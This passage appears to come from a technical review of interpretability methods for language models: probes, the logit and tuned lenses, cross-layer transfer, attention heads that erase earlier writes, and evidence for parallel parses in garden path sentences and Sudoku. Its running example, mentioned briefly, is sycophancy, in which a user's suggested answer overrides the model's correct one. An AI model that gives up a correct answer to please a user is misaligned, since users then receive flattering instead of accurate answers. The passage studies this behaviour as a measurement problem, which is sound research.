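The proposal is therefore useful as a description of curves, but little evidence supports it as a theory of when concepts form. Henry published seven predictions in advance, and the second version of the paper, from August 2026, confirms none of them. The first version, from May, reported that concepts appear in a fairly consistent order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47, but the recalculated figure is 0.05. Finding a zone is not evidence for the theory either, because the method assigns every layer to one. Henry also acknowledges that the causal check is partly circular, because it removes the direction between the class averages and then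 measures how much closer the classes are. A test on the models' next-token predictions, which avoids this problem, found no advantage for peak layers over matched controls.

### How a score rises without new information

The ResNet-50 probes improved with depth although no layer could add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio state this limit as the data processing inequality, which applies when $Y$ is computed from $X$, and $Z$ from $Y$ alone:

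$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A probe can still improve. Suppose, for example, that an activation contains two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. A logistic regression probe on the two numbers does no better than guessing. If an MLP adds their product as a third number, the regression predicts the label perfectly, although the first two numbers already determined it.

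The same is true of facts. "The capital of Illinois" determines the answer Springfield before the first layer runs, but a linear probe may not be able to read it until an MLP has retrieved it. Even an untrained network can improve a probe's score. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a digit classifier with random weights, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

The inequality covers all token positions together, so a single position can still gain information. The last token of "Answer:" starts with the same vector in every prompt, so everything its position later contains about the question arrives through attention. A sudden rise there may show when attention moved the answer to that position. Another position could have held the answer for several layers before that, as Wong and colleagues found at the line break after the last option. Probing earlier positions too helps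 distinguish when the answer was computed from when it was moved.

Probe scores can fall across layers instead of rising. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026), probe accuracy for linguistic traits rose sharply in the early to middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and then levelled off. But in Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

### Comparing two hypotheses

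The accuracy curves for two hypotheses can cross even if the model hasn't switched from one to the other, because the accuracy of guessing depends on the number of classes. Suppose hypothesis A has a two-way label and hypothesis B a four-way label. At layer 10, the probe for A is right 60% of the time and the probe for B 45%. At layer 20, the figures are 70% and 80%, so the curves cross. If we rescale them so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, A goes from 0.20 to 0.40 and B from 0.27 to 0.73, so B was ahead at both layers. Unequal class sizes can also produce a misleading crossing.

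Correcting for chance is not enough if one label is easier to predict from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For the Othello probes, Garg's floor came from a classifier that used who had placed each disc but did not account for later captures. It classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, above the linear probe's 74%. For "mine" and "theirs", the floor was 81%, well below the probe's 99%. In the sycophancy example, the floor for the suggested-answer probe is close to 100%, because the prompt states the letter.

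The best remedy is to match the labels from the start, with the same number of options, the same balance and the same test items. Even then, two separately trained probes may not score on the same scale. We can avoid this with a single answer-letter probe, trained on prompts without a suggestion and then frozen and applied at the same layer to the conflict items. For each item, we subtract its score for the suggested letter from its score for the correct one:

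$$m_l = s_l(\text{correct}) - s_l(\text{suggested})$$

A positive margin means the correct answer leads according to this probe. Tracking the margin for each item is important because the average can change sign when no item's margin does. Suppose half the items go from +1 to +3 and the other half from −2 to −2.5. The average rises from −0.5 to +0.25, but every item keeps the same leader.

We should also put a confidence interval on the crossing layer. *Derivational Probing* repeats its training with five random seeds and shows the spread in the expected layer. For a logistic regression, changing only the optimiser's starting point has little effect because the loss is convex, so the seeds should also change the training sample and the split. We can then resample whole questions, recompute the margins and record the crossing layer each time. If it ranges from 14 to 26, the data don't support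 a claim that the crossing happens at layer 20.

### Testing a probe at other layers

Refitting a probe at every layer shows whether the hypothesis can be linearly decoded there, but not whether it is encoded the same way across layers. To check that, we can train a probe at each layer, freeze it and test it at all the others. The results form a cross-layer transfer matrix, with one row per training layer and one column per test layer. The diagonal, where the training and test layers match, is the ordinary layer-by-layer curve from the refitted probes.

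Suppose the correct-answer probe trained at layer 20 is frozen and scores 85% there, 80% at layer 24 and 27% at layer 32, while a probe refit at layer 32 still reaches 61%. The answer is still decodable at layer 32, but no longer in the form that the layer-20 probe learned. Someone using only the frozen probe could wrongly conclude that the answer had almost vanished.

Neuroscientists use the same kind of matrix for brain recordings, with moments in time instead of layers. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares the time each decoder keeps working to the time the information stays decodable. If each decoder fails much sooner, the code is changing. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* adds that a decoder's failure to transfer shows a change in the code only if the noise is stable. Network layers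 can violate that assumption too, because the size and spread of activations change with depth.

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) applied the method to pairs of Greek sentences that differ only in word order. In an 8-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well among roughly layers 5 to 19. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 had an AUC below chance on earlier layers, and the signs of the probe weights flipped around layer 22. The researchers conclude that late layers recode the sentences towards the usual word order.

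The evidence that the format changes is stronger than the evidence for that direction. The late probe labelled 99.3% of the unusual sentences as usual, but it also labelled 98.0% of the usual ones as usual, which a shifted threshold could explain. The AUC is more informative because thresholds don't affect it. However, the probes used only four summary statistics of each layer's activations, and decoding in the last layers was close to chance, so the late weights may reflect little signal. The pattern did recur with 1,024 sentences and in two closely related models.

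### Checking the timing against a known optimum

In ordinary language models, nobody knows in advance how good a prediction should be after a given amount of processing. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar for which the best possible scores are known. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol and is expanded through three levels of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others. The model is given every token except the last, which it has to predict.

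The grammar creates competing hypotheses. The last three tokens may come from one three-way rule, or the last two may come from a two-way rule while the token before them belongs to another branch. Let $v$ be the number of symbols at each level and $f$ the fraction of possible combinations that the grammar allows. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, is then approximately

$$\ln(vf) \quad\text{or}\quad \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

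The smaller value is the loss when a predictor has enough information to determine that a three-way rule applies, and the larger value is the loss when it doesn't. With $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$, as in the experiments, the losses are 0.69 and 1.21. Using more of the sentence lowers the loss further. The best method is the inside-outside algorithm, which first combines tokens into larger units, then uses the whole context to reject wrong units and predict the missing token.

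Parley found a similar order in models with six and 12 layers. Linear probes could read the most abstract of the tested hidden symbols from about the middle layer onward. The loss of last-token probes kept falling through the second half of the network until it roughly reached the optimum. When every rule was three-way, which made the structure unambiguous, a three-layer model needed fewer layers. Its last-token probes reached the optimum for one level of rules after the first layer, for two levels after the second and for all three after the last.

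The optimum marks the finishing point without an arbitrary threshold, because no later layer can predict better on average. The starting point is less certain, because information may be present before a linear probe can read it. The probes for the abstract symbol and the last token used different positions, 9 and 26, so their curves show the order of two steps across the sentence, not a change in which hypothesis leads at one token.

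## How later layers override an earlier hypothesis, and what a probe then sees

A probe may find one hypothesis at layer 10 even though the model outputs another. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so there are few ways this can happen. A later layer may leave the first hypothesis in place and write a competing one more strongly. It may instead cancel the first hypothesis by writing its negative. The model may also re-encode the hypothesis in another direction or at another token position, where the layers that produce the output may or may not read it. Or the hypothesis may stay in a direction that no later layer reads, while the output comes from something else.

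### A residual stream with three numbers

We can work through all of these with a yes/no question and a residual stream of only three numbers. Let $e$ be the answer that the early layers favour, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let $r$ be the rival answer, coded the same way. The four combinations of $e$ and $r$ are equally common, so a probe can learn one separately from the other. The conflict items are those where $r = -e$. The model's output map adds the first two numbers and ignores the third:

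$$\text{score(yes)} - \text{score(no)} = x_1 + x_2$$

At layer 10 the activation is $(2e, 0, 0)$, so the early answer is ahead. The unread case must instead start at $(0, 0, 2e)$, because otherwise the output map would read the hypothesis directly. We add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number to represent everything else in the stream, and we leave out normalisation.

On a conflict item with $e = 1$ and $r = -1$, the early hypothesis contributes $2e = 2$ to the output score. If a later layer adds $3r$ to the second number, the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model answers "no", although the early hypothesis is intact. In the other cases the rival adds only $r$, which is too small to outweigh $2e$, so a layer must also change the first number. Adding $-2e$ cancels the hypothesis, and adding $-3e$ over-cancels it, leaving $-e$. To re-encode the hypothesis, a layer subtracts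 $2e$ from the first number and adds $2e$ to the third.

The best linear probe for $e$ at layer 10 classifies by the sign of the number that contains $e$. With noise of 1, its accuracy is 98% for a signal of 2, 84% for a signal of 1, and 50% for no signal. The frozen probe in the table is this layer-10 probe applied unchanged at layer 20, and the refit probe is a new probe trained there. The logit lens columns give $x_1 + x_2$ for our conflict item without noise, so a positive number favours the early answer.

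| Fate of the early hypothesis | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Refit probe | Frozen probe | Logit lens at layer 10 | Logit lens at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | $(2e, 0, 0)$ | $(2e, 3r, 0)$ | 98% | 98% | +2 | −1 |
| Cancelled | $(2e, 0, 0)$ | $(0, r, 0)$ | 50% | 50% | +2 | −1 |
| Over-cancelled | $(2e, 0, 0)$ | $(-e, r, 0)$ | 84% | 16% | +2 | −2 |
| Re-encoded | $(2e, 0, 0)$ | $(0, r, 2e)$ | 98% | 50% | +2 | −1 |
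| Unread | $(0, 0, 2e)$ | $(0, r, 2e)$ | 98% | 98% | 0 | −1 |

At layer 20 the logit lens favours the rival in every row, so it can't show how the early hypothesis was overridden. Comparing the two probes narrows the possible explanations. In the over-cancelled row, the refit probe learns a negative weight and still succeeds, while the frozen probe is wrong 84% of the time. A score that far below chance means the information is present with its sign reversed.

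The re-encoded and unread rows end with exactly the same activation, and only the frozen probe separates them, because it depends on where the hypothesis was at layer 10. The probes can't separate the outweighed and unread rows, but an intervention at layer 20 can. Flipping $e$ there lowers the output score from −1 to −5 in the outweighed row and has no effect in the unread row.

A later layer can make a re-encoded hypothesis affect the answer again. If layer 25 copied the third number back into the first, the score would be 2 − 1 = +1 and the model would answer "yes" after all. The logit lens would then show the leading answer change twice, even though a refit probe could decode $e$ throughout.

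Two mistakes can make these patterns misleading. The first is to train the refit probe only on conflict items. There $r$ is always $-e$, so the probe can use the rival's number with its sign reversed. It would then score 84% in the cancelled row, even though the earlier hypothesis is gone. The second mistake is to treat every below-chance score as over-cancellation. Suppose both hypotheses write to the same yes/no direction, so that the first number becomes $2e + 3r$. On conflict items this equals $-e$, and the frozen probe scores 16%, the same as after over-cancellation. We can distinguish the two cases by testing the frozen probe on items where the hypotheses agree. If they share a direction, the first number is $5e$ on these items and the probe is almost always right. After over-cancellation, it still scores 16%.

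### The logit lens is a probe with the model's own weights

The lens columns needed no training, because the logit lens takes its weights from the model:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_l)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's final normalisation. Each row acts as a linear probe for one token. To compare answer C with answer B, we subtract one row from the other:

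$$m_l = (w_C - w_B)\cdot \text{norm}(x_l)$$

In the toy stream, this difference between rows is $(1, 1, 0)$. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the model's output as a function of $x_l$ plus everything the later layers add. They point out that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The logit lens therefore shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer $l$.

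A good lens score is stronger evidence than a good probe score. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) explains that a good lens score means the answer lies along a direction from which the model later decodes its output. A trained probe may find the answer in a direction that the output map does not use, as in the unread row.

A poor lens score is much harder to interpret. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to match $W_U$. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of two older language models, BLOOM and OPT-125M.

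The lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the averages at the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. If the lens generally overrates "Chicago" in the middle layers, Chicago will appear to lead Springfield there before the model has retrieved anything about Illinois. Halawi and colleagues corrected for this in two-way tasks by comparing a label's probability with its own median across the dataset, rather than with the other label's probability. Studies of competing answers need a similar correction before they report that one answer overtakes another.

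### Why the tuned lens can hide a disagreement

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these problems. It first passes the activation through a learned matrix $A_l$ and adds a learned constant $b_l$, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

The matrix translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the constant stands in for what later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to minimise the difference between the lens's distribution and the model's final one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

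$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned},\,l}\big)\Big]$$

The resulting lens is less biased than the logit lens and predicts the next token better. But this objective trains the lens to predict the model's final output from every layer, even when an intermediate layer favours a different one, as happens in an override.

The toy stream shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the activation at layer 10 is $(2e, 0, r)$, where the third number is a trace of the user's suggestion that no later layer reads. Attention then fetches the suggestion from the prompt and adds $3r$ to the second number, so the final score is $2e + 3r$. Without noise, the tuned lens at layer 10 can reproduce this score exactly by adding the first number to three times the third. On our conflict item it gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the rival seems to lead from layer 10, whereas the logit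 lens gives +2. The correlation the tuned lens uses is real, but using it hides the disagreement we were looking for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that on prompts requiring an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip to the output instead of showing the step. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), switching to the tuned lens also made concepts appear at earlier layers. For geography at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the paper's measure of how accessible a concept is rose from 0.26 to 0.70.

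Some evidence also supports the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether training had merely biased the lens's early-layer predictions and concluded that they reflect information in those layers. Belrose and colleagues took directions that influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's own activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is evidence against unused traces being common in ordinary text. It doesn't solve the timing problem, because the lens can still make a prediction too early by using information that the model doesn't use until several layers later.

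Researchers usually fit the tuned lens to general text, where suggestions and correct answers rarely conflict, so it may not learn to predict the override in place of the earlier answer. Belrose and colleagues still saw accuracy peak and then fall when prompts contained false examples. If the tuned lens shows a disagreement between layers, that is therefore fairly good evidence that they differed, but finding none is only weak evidence that they agreed. This applies to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the tuned lens to compare an unbiased answer with a sycophantic one at each layer.

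*Verbalizable Representations* proposes a Jacobian lens that replaces the learned matrix with an average causal effect:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_l}\right]$$

$J_l$ measures how a small change at layer $l$ alters the final activation, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later token positions. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ is the identity matrix. In the last toy example, changing the third number has no effect on the output, so the Jacobian lens gives it no weight and returns +2. If a later layer did read that number, the lens would include its effect before that layer had run.

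The leading token can change between layers without one hypothesis overriding another, even when the lens is accurate. In one experiment from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to evaluate 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in some middle layers, "seven" in later ones and the rest of "crookedly" in the final layers. These aren't competing hypotheses, because nine is an intermediate result in computing seven, and the rest of "crookedly" is part of the copying task.

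### Using a frozen probe on a real model

In the toy stream, each direction means the same thing at every layer unless a layer is designed to move something, but real activations drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues measured this drift by training a tuned lens at one layer of Pythia 12B and testing it at another. The loss rose only slightly between neighbouring layers, and it rose more between layers whose activations varied in different directions (a rank correlation of −0.78 with their similarity). From about layer 5, a few dimensions had very large variance, and lenses trained on these later layers did worse on earlier layers than lenses trained on earlier layers did on later ones.

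A frozen probe can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to a rival hypothesis. To account for this, we can also run it on neutral items, which are the same questions without the user's suggestion. Suppose the accuracy of a probe for the correct answer, frozen at layer 20, falls from 85% to 75% at layer 28 on neutral items and from 85% to 40% on conflict items. Drift could explain about 10 points of the 45-point fall on conflict items, but the other 35 need another explanation. If accuracy falls just as far on both, the model probably re-encodes the answer as part of its normal processing, and there is no sign of an override.

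It also helps to refit the threshold at each layer on the neutral items while keeping the probe's direction fixed. Otherwise a shift that affects all items could look like lost information. Fitting the threshold on the conflict items would be a mistake, because the rival hypothesis's effect may also be a shift, which the new threshold could hide.

### Heads that erase what an earlier head wrote

The clearest evidence that transformers cancel their own writes comes from a small model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, which has four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later activation $a$, they used the projection ratio:

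$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along its original direction. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. Together they typically subtracted 91% of the first-layer head's output. In a quarter of cases they subtracted at least 113%, which would over-cancel the output unless something else made up the difference.

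To check that these six heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues removed its output from the values the six heads read, but otherwise left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. So the six heads do read the earlier head's output and write its negative. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints of this.

Whether a probe can decode a 12% remainder depends on the noise. In the toy stream, the signal would shrink from 2 to 0.24, and a refit probe would be right 59% of the time. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the probe would be right 99% of the time. A refit probe can therefore score highly even when the model has erased most of a hypothesis.

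The erasure also made the results of direct logit attribution misleading. This method is related to the logit lens and applies the output map to a single component's output. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and the method showed the first-layer head raising "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so it wasn't responding to the sentence. Later heads remove most of this contribution. A logit lens applied before they act would include it, and could show support for "bottom" rising and then falling on any prompt.

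The study by Janiak and colleagues provides only limited evidence about overrides, because the erased output hardly depended on the text, at least for the tokens tested, and so was probably not a hypothesis about the next word. They see the erasure as a way to free up space in the residual stream. They examined one head in one small model and did not test whether larger models erase losing answers in the same way.

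### An answer that moves from position to letter

Re-encoding is easy to mistake for a change of answer. Wong and colleagues reassigned the option letters and probed the model at two points. At the line break after the last option, their probes tracked the chosen option's position in the list, and near the answer they tracked its new letter. If the model chooses the third option and that option is now labelled A, a probe trained on ordinary questions, where the third option is C, gives "C" at the line break, and another probe gives "A" just before the answer. The model seems to have switched from C to A, although it chose the same option throughout.

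At the line break, the winning position became harder to decode in later layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that it no longer has to stay readable there once attention has copied it to the tokens near the answer. But copying by attention leaves the source unchanged, so later layers must also have cancelled or re-encoded the winning position at the line break, or added enough other information to obscure it.

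Wong and colleagues then used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching one from another run. They used pairs of prompts that differed in which letter or option text was correct, and replaced only the part of the activation that the winner probe reads. This had almost no effect on the model's answer when done at the line break or at the word "Answer", but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter.

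A probe could decode the winner at the line break after the last option, but that copy of it barely influenced the answer. At the line break after each option, probes could also decode whether that option was correct, and patching a single direction there did influence the answer. In prompts with swapped letters, this patch restored 87% of the original answer's score in Llama-3.2-3B and 45% in Qwen3-8B when options were matched by letter, but it had almost no effect when they were matched by text. The model may therefore combine these separate signals close to the answer, without ever using the winner decoded after the last option.

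### Decodable early, influential late

A hypothesis can also be easiest to decode where it has the least effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model infers its conversation partner's expertise. In the dialogues, which were about planning research, a language model played characters at four levels of expertise. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best in the early layers, and their accuracy fell close to chance before the middle of the network. An attribute stated outright in the prompt could be decoded at every layer, so the drop wasn't a general loss of decodability.

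The researchers then injected the difference between expertise levels into the activations and measured the change in a readout at a fixed late layer. Injecting it at the layer where the probe did best had almost no effect on the readout. When they injected it past the model's midpoint, the difference reached the readout nearly in full, and the effect was more than ten times as large.

The researchers supplied the difference themselves, so the late result doesn't prove that the model was still using its own estimate of expertise there. An injection close to the readout also passes through fewer layers that could alter it, so we should expect some increase. The early result is more useful here, although it comes from a single model and synthetic conversations. If expertise had faced a competing hypothesis in this experiment, which it didn't, the early peak and later fall in probe accuracy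 would have looked like an override, even though the early activation had almost no influence on the later layers.

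## Evidence that middle layers hold several hypotheses at once

A change of answer in late layers is an override of one hypothesis by another only if the model had already formed the losing one. It therefore matters whether middle layers ever hold several hypotheses at once. Researchers have looked for this in garden path sentences, Sudoku puzzles, regression problems and artificial processes with hidden states. Many of their results are averaged over inputs, which can make a model look undecided when it isn't.

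### How an average can hide commitment

Suppose we run a probe on ten ambiguous fragments like the one about the politician, and its outputs average 0.6 for the object reading and 0.4 for the subject reading. The probe may have given the object reading 0.6 on every fragment, or it may have given it 1 on six fragments and 0 on the other four. In the second case, the output for each fragment supports only one reading.

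| Probe outputs for the object reading | Average | Smaller of the two averages | Average of the smaller output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten fragments | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 on six fragments, 0 on four | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column takes the smaller of the two outputs, $\min(p, 1-p)$, for each fragment and then averages. This separates the two cases, whereas averaging first and then taking the smaller number gives 0.4 for both. A histogram of the individual outputs is even better, because it has one peak at 0.6 in the first case and peaks at 0 and 1 in the second.

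More data doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 fragments, the average in the second case would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points but still wouldn't describe any individual fragment.

The same check works on a model's behaviour. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* reports results from 100 sampled continuations per prompt, which give each prompt its own split between the readings. One set has 20 prompts such as "The employees understood the contract", where "the contract" may be the object of "understood" or the subject of a new clause ("the contract would be changed"). GPT-2's continuations usually fit the object reading, but most prompts produced some of both kinds, and a few produced more that fit the new-clause reading. The uncertainty is therefore present within individual prompts as well as between them.

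These splits describe the model's output, not its middle layers, but they can be used to check a probe. If the probe's probabilities reflect how much weight each reading has in the model, the probe should assign a higher probability to the new-clause reading on prompts that produce more new-clause continuations.

### A probe's probability is not the model's credence

The probe estimates how often a label is correct among training examples with similar activations. This can differ from the model's credence, which is the weight the hypothesis has when the model computes its output. So even for a single fragment, a probe output of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is split between hypotheses.

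Suppose a model always commits fully, adding 1 along some direction for the object reading and −1 for the subject reading. The rest of the activation adds noise along that direction with a standard deviation of 2, and the probe has no other way to tell the readings apart. If both labels are equally common, the best possible probe is

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2x}{2^2}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

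At $x = 1$, the average value for the object reading, this gives 0.62. The probe's outputs cluster around the middle even though the probe is perfectly calibrated and the model represents only one reading. A histogram doesn't help, because with this much noise it has only one peak.

The probe's output also depends on its training data. If 90% of the training examples have the object reading instead of 50%, the odds of that reading go up ninefold, and the output for the same activation rises from 0.62 to 0.94 with no change in the model.

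Unambiguous fragments help distinguish uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the probe. If the probe also outputs 0.6 when the grammar allows only one reading, an output of 0.6 on ambiguous fragments is not evidence of competing readings. The relevant measure is how much more probability the probe gives a reading when the grammar allows it than when the grammar excludes it.

### Two parses of one sentence

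Hanna and Mueller tested whether Pythia-70m, a very small language model, represents both readings of ambiguous fragments. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct an activation from a few features in a large dictionary. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference between the two continuations. They kept the most influential features and labelled them by hand.

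This left 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" may be the object of "knew" or the subject of a new clause. One feature responds to object nouns, another to subjects of embedded clauses, and another to places where a subordinate clause could end.

On ambiguous fragments, features for both readings were active in the upper layers. Their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and for each reading more than half of the features were active. These are also averages, but they show that on at least some sentences the model did not fully commit to one reading. If each sentence activated features for only one reading, the two shares could add up to at most 100%, and both exceed 50%. However, if the shares were 51% each, as few as 2% of sentences would have to activate features for both readings.

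The weakest step is inferring a reading from an active feature. The object feature also responds to nouns after prepositions. The clause-end feature responds wherever a clause could end, so it may reflect what the grammar allows rather than how the model parses the sentence. The selected features also don't fully account for the model's preference, since they reproduce only 20% of it for the guitarist's type and overshoot it more than threefold for the politician's type.

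The features affect the output. Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the clause-end signal from "bill" to the verb. This reversed the model's usual preference for the object reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. Similar interventions worked in the larger Gemma-2-2b, but the finding that features for both readings are active together comes from Pythia-70m.

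Hanna and Mueller's second test used probes that take the vectors of two words from the same layer and predict whether the first depends on the second, the second depends on the first, or neither does. If "bill" depends on "signed", it is the object, and if there is no relation, it is the subject of a new clause. On average, the probes gave both readings moderate probability at every layer except the last, where the probes worked poorly. Because these probes are MLPs, the result doesn't show that the readings are linearly encoded.

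This result is weaker than the one from the features. The three probabilities must sum to one, and an average over sentences doesn't show whether the probe split its probability between readings on any single sentence. Hanna and Mueller also ran the probes on unambiguous versions of the sentences. The correct reading usually got the highest probability, but the excluded one still got some in most cases. For "After the politician arrived the bill", the probes barely favoured the correct reading, if at all. If the subject reading gets 0.35 after "signed" and 0.25 after "rejected", which rules that reading out, then only 0.10 of the 0.35 can be due to the ambiguity.

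The probes seem to rely on some of the same information as the model. In layers 3 and 4, about 35–45% of the features that most influenced the model's preference were also among those that most influenced the probe, compared with almost none expected by chance.

The probe design comes from *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2. They began with a linear probe that maps word vectors into a space where words close in the parse tree are close together. Joining the nearest words gives a tree. For "Even though the band left the party", the tree attached "party" to "left". After the next word, "went", the tree changed because "party" was closer to "went" than to "left". This method always gives one tree, so it can't show two parses at once.

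Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict a parser's steps, which gives every possible parse a probability. One version kept the distances from the linear map, and another replaced them with an MLP. The researchers then edited GPT-2's activations in small increments to raise the probability that a probe gave to one parse. Edits towards either reading made matching continuations more likely when they used the MLP probe, but edits using the linear-map version did not have the expected effect.

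The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations that fit the subject reading became about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

If pushing an activation towards the subject reading makes "was" more likely, the model can respond to that reading, but the edit may have introduced it. A better test removes the weaker reading and checks whether "was" becomes less likely. Hanna and Mueller's method for selecting features comes closer to this, because it estimates the effect of switching off features that are already active. Their result is therefore the best evidence so far that a language model holds two parses at once.

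Gemma-2-2b may use the two readings only to predict the next word. Hanna and Mueller also gave it complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those it used to predict the next word (0% for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other).

### Why mild surprise is weak evidence

A model's mild surprise at "was" may not mean that it kept the subject reading as well as the object reading. Timkey and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, although they set out to explain why garden path sentences surprise language models much less than they surprise people.

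"The girl fed the lamb was upset" means that the girl who was fed the lamb was upset. Readers take over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than in a version with "who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal at these words is about 4 bits higher. In ordinary text, reading time increases by about 2 milliseconds per bit, so the higher surprisal predicts a delay of only 8 milliseconds. One possible explanation is that models maintain more parses at once than people do.

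To test this, Timkey and colleagues reduced the number of parses that their parse-building model kept. This increased the predicted delay, but it was still far too small even when they removed every parse consistent with the correct reading.

So a model can lack the correct reading and still show only mild surprisal when the sentence requires it, which makes GPT-2's mild surprisal at "was" weak evidence that it held both readings. The main uncertainty is whether the result carries over to GPT-2, which is a transformer, because the parsing model is a recurrent network. There can also be more parses than readings, since several parses on the list can treat "the lamb" the same way.

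### Permitted digits in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow avoid the averaging problem almost entirely. They trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then probed the residual stream at the token that marks the end of the clues, before the model makes its first move.

For each pair of a Sudoku cell and a digit, a separate binary probe predicted whether the digit was permitted there, meaning that it didn't yet appear in the cell's row, column or 3×3 box. In layers 4 to 6, these 729 linear probes identified the complete set of permitted digits for essentially every cell in the test puzzles. Because the probes are separate, several digits can score high for the same cell. The probes were also correct on individual cells, so the result can't come from averaging over cells with different single digits.

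But a set of permitted digits may be only a record of constraints. Let $r$, $c$ and $b$ be 1 if the digit already appears in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit is permitted only if all three are 0, and a linear score can check this:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} - (r + c + b)$$

The score is positive if the digit is permitted and negative if it isn't. A linear probe can therefore find the permitted digits in any activation that linearly encodes which digits each row, column and box already contains, even if the model hasn't evaluated any of them as a possible move.

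The geometry of the probes fits this explanation closely. If $r$, $c$ and $b$ have orthogonal directions of equal length, the probe directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one row, column or box, and 2/3 if they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow found averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 at layer 6, and values near 0 for cells that share none. They also trained 243 probes for whether a digit appears in a given row, column or box, which were also perfect in the middle layers. They conclude that the model organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, not by cells.

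Suppose a Sudoku cell permits 2, 5 and 7. These digits would be competing hypotheses if the model compared them with one another. Some evidence suggests that the model at least supports them as possible moves, since several attention heads in the middle layers raise the output scores of digits missing from a row, column or box and lower the scores of digits already there. But this pattern follows from the constraints alone and is not evidence that the model ranks 5 above 7.

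The best place to look for real competition between hypotheses is where the solver that generated the training examples has to guess. When simple deduction fails, the solver picks one of the cells with the fewest permitted digits, tries one of those digits, and backtracks if it leads to a contradiction. It tries the digits in random order, so a well-trained model should give each permitted digit in the chosen cell about the same probability. A probe's output at these points could be compared with those expected probabilities.

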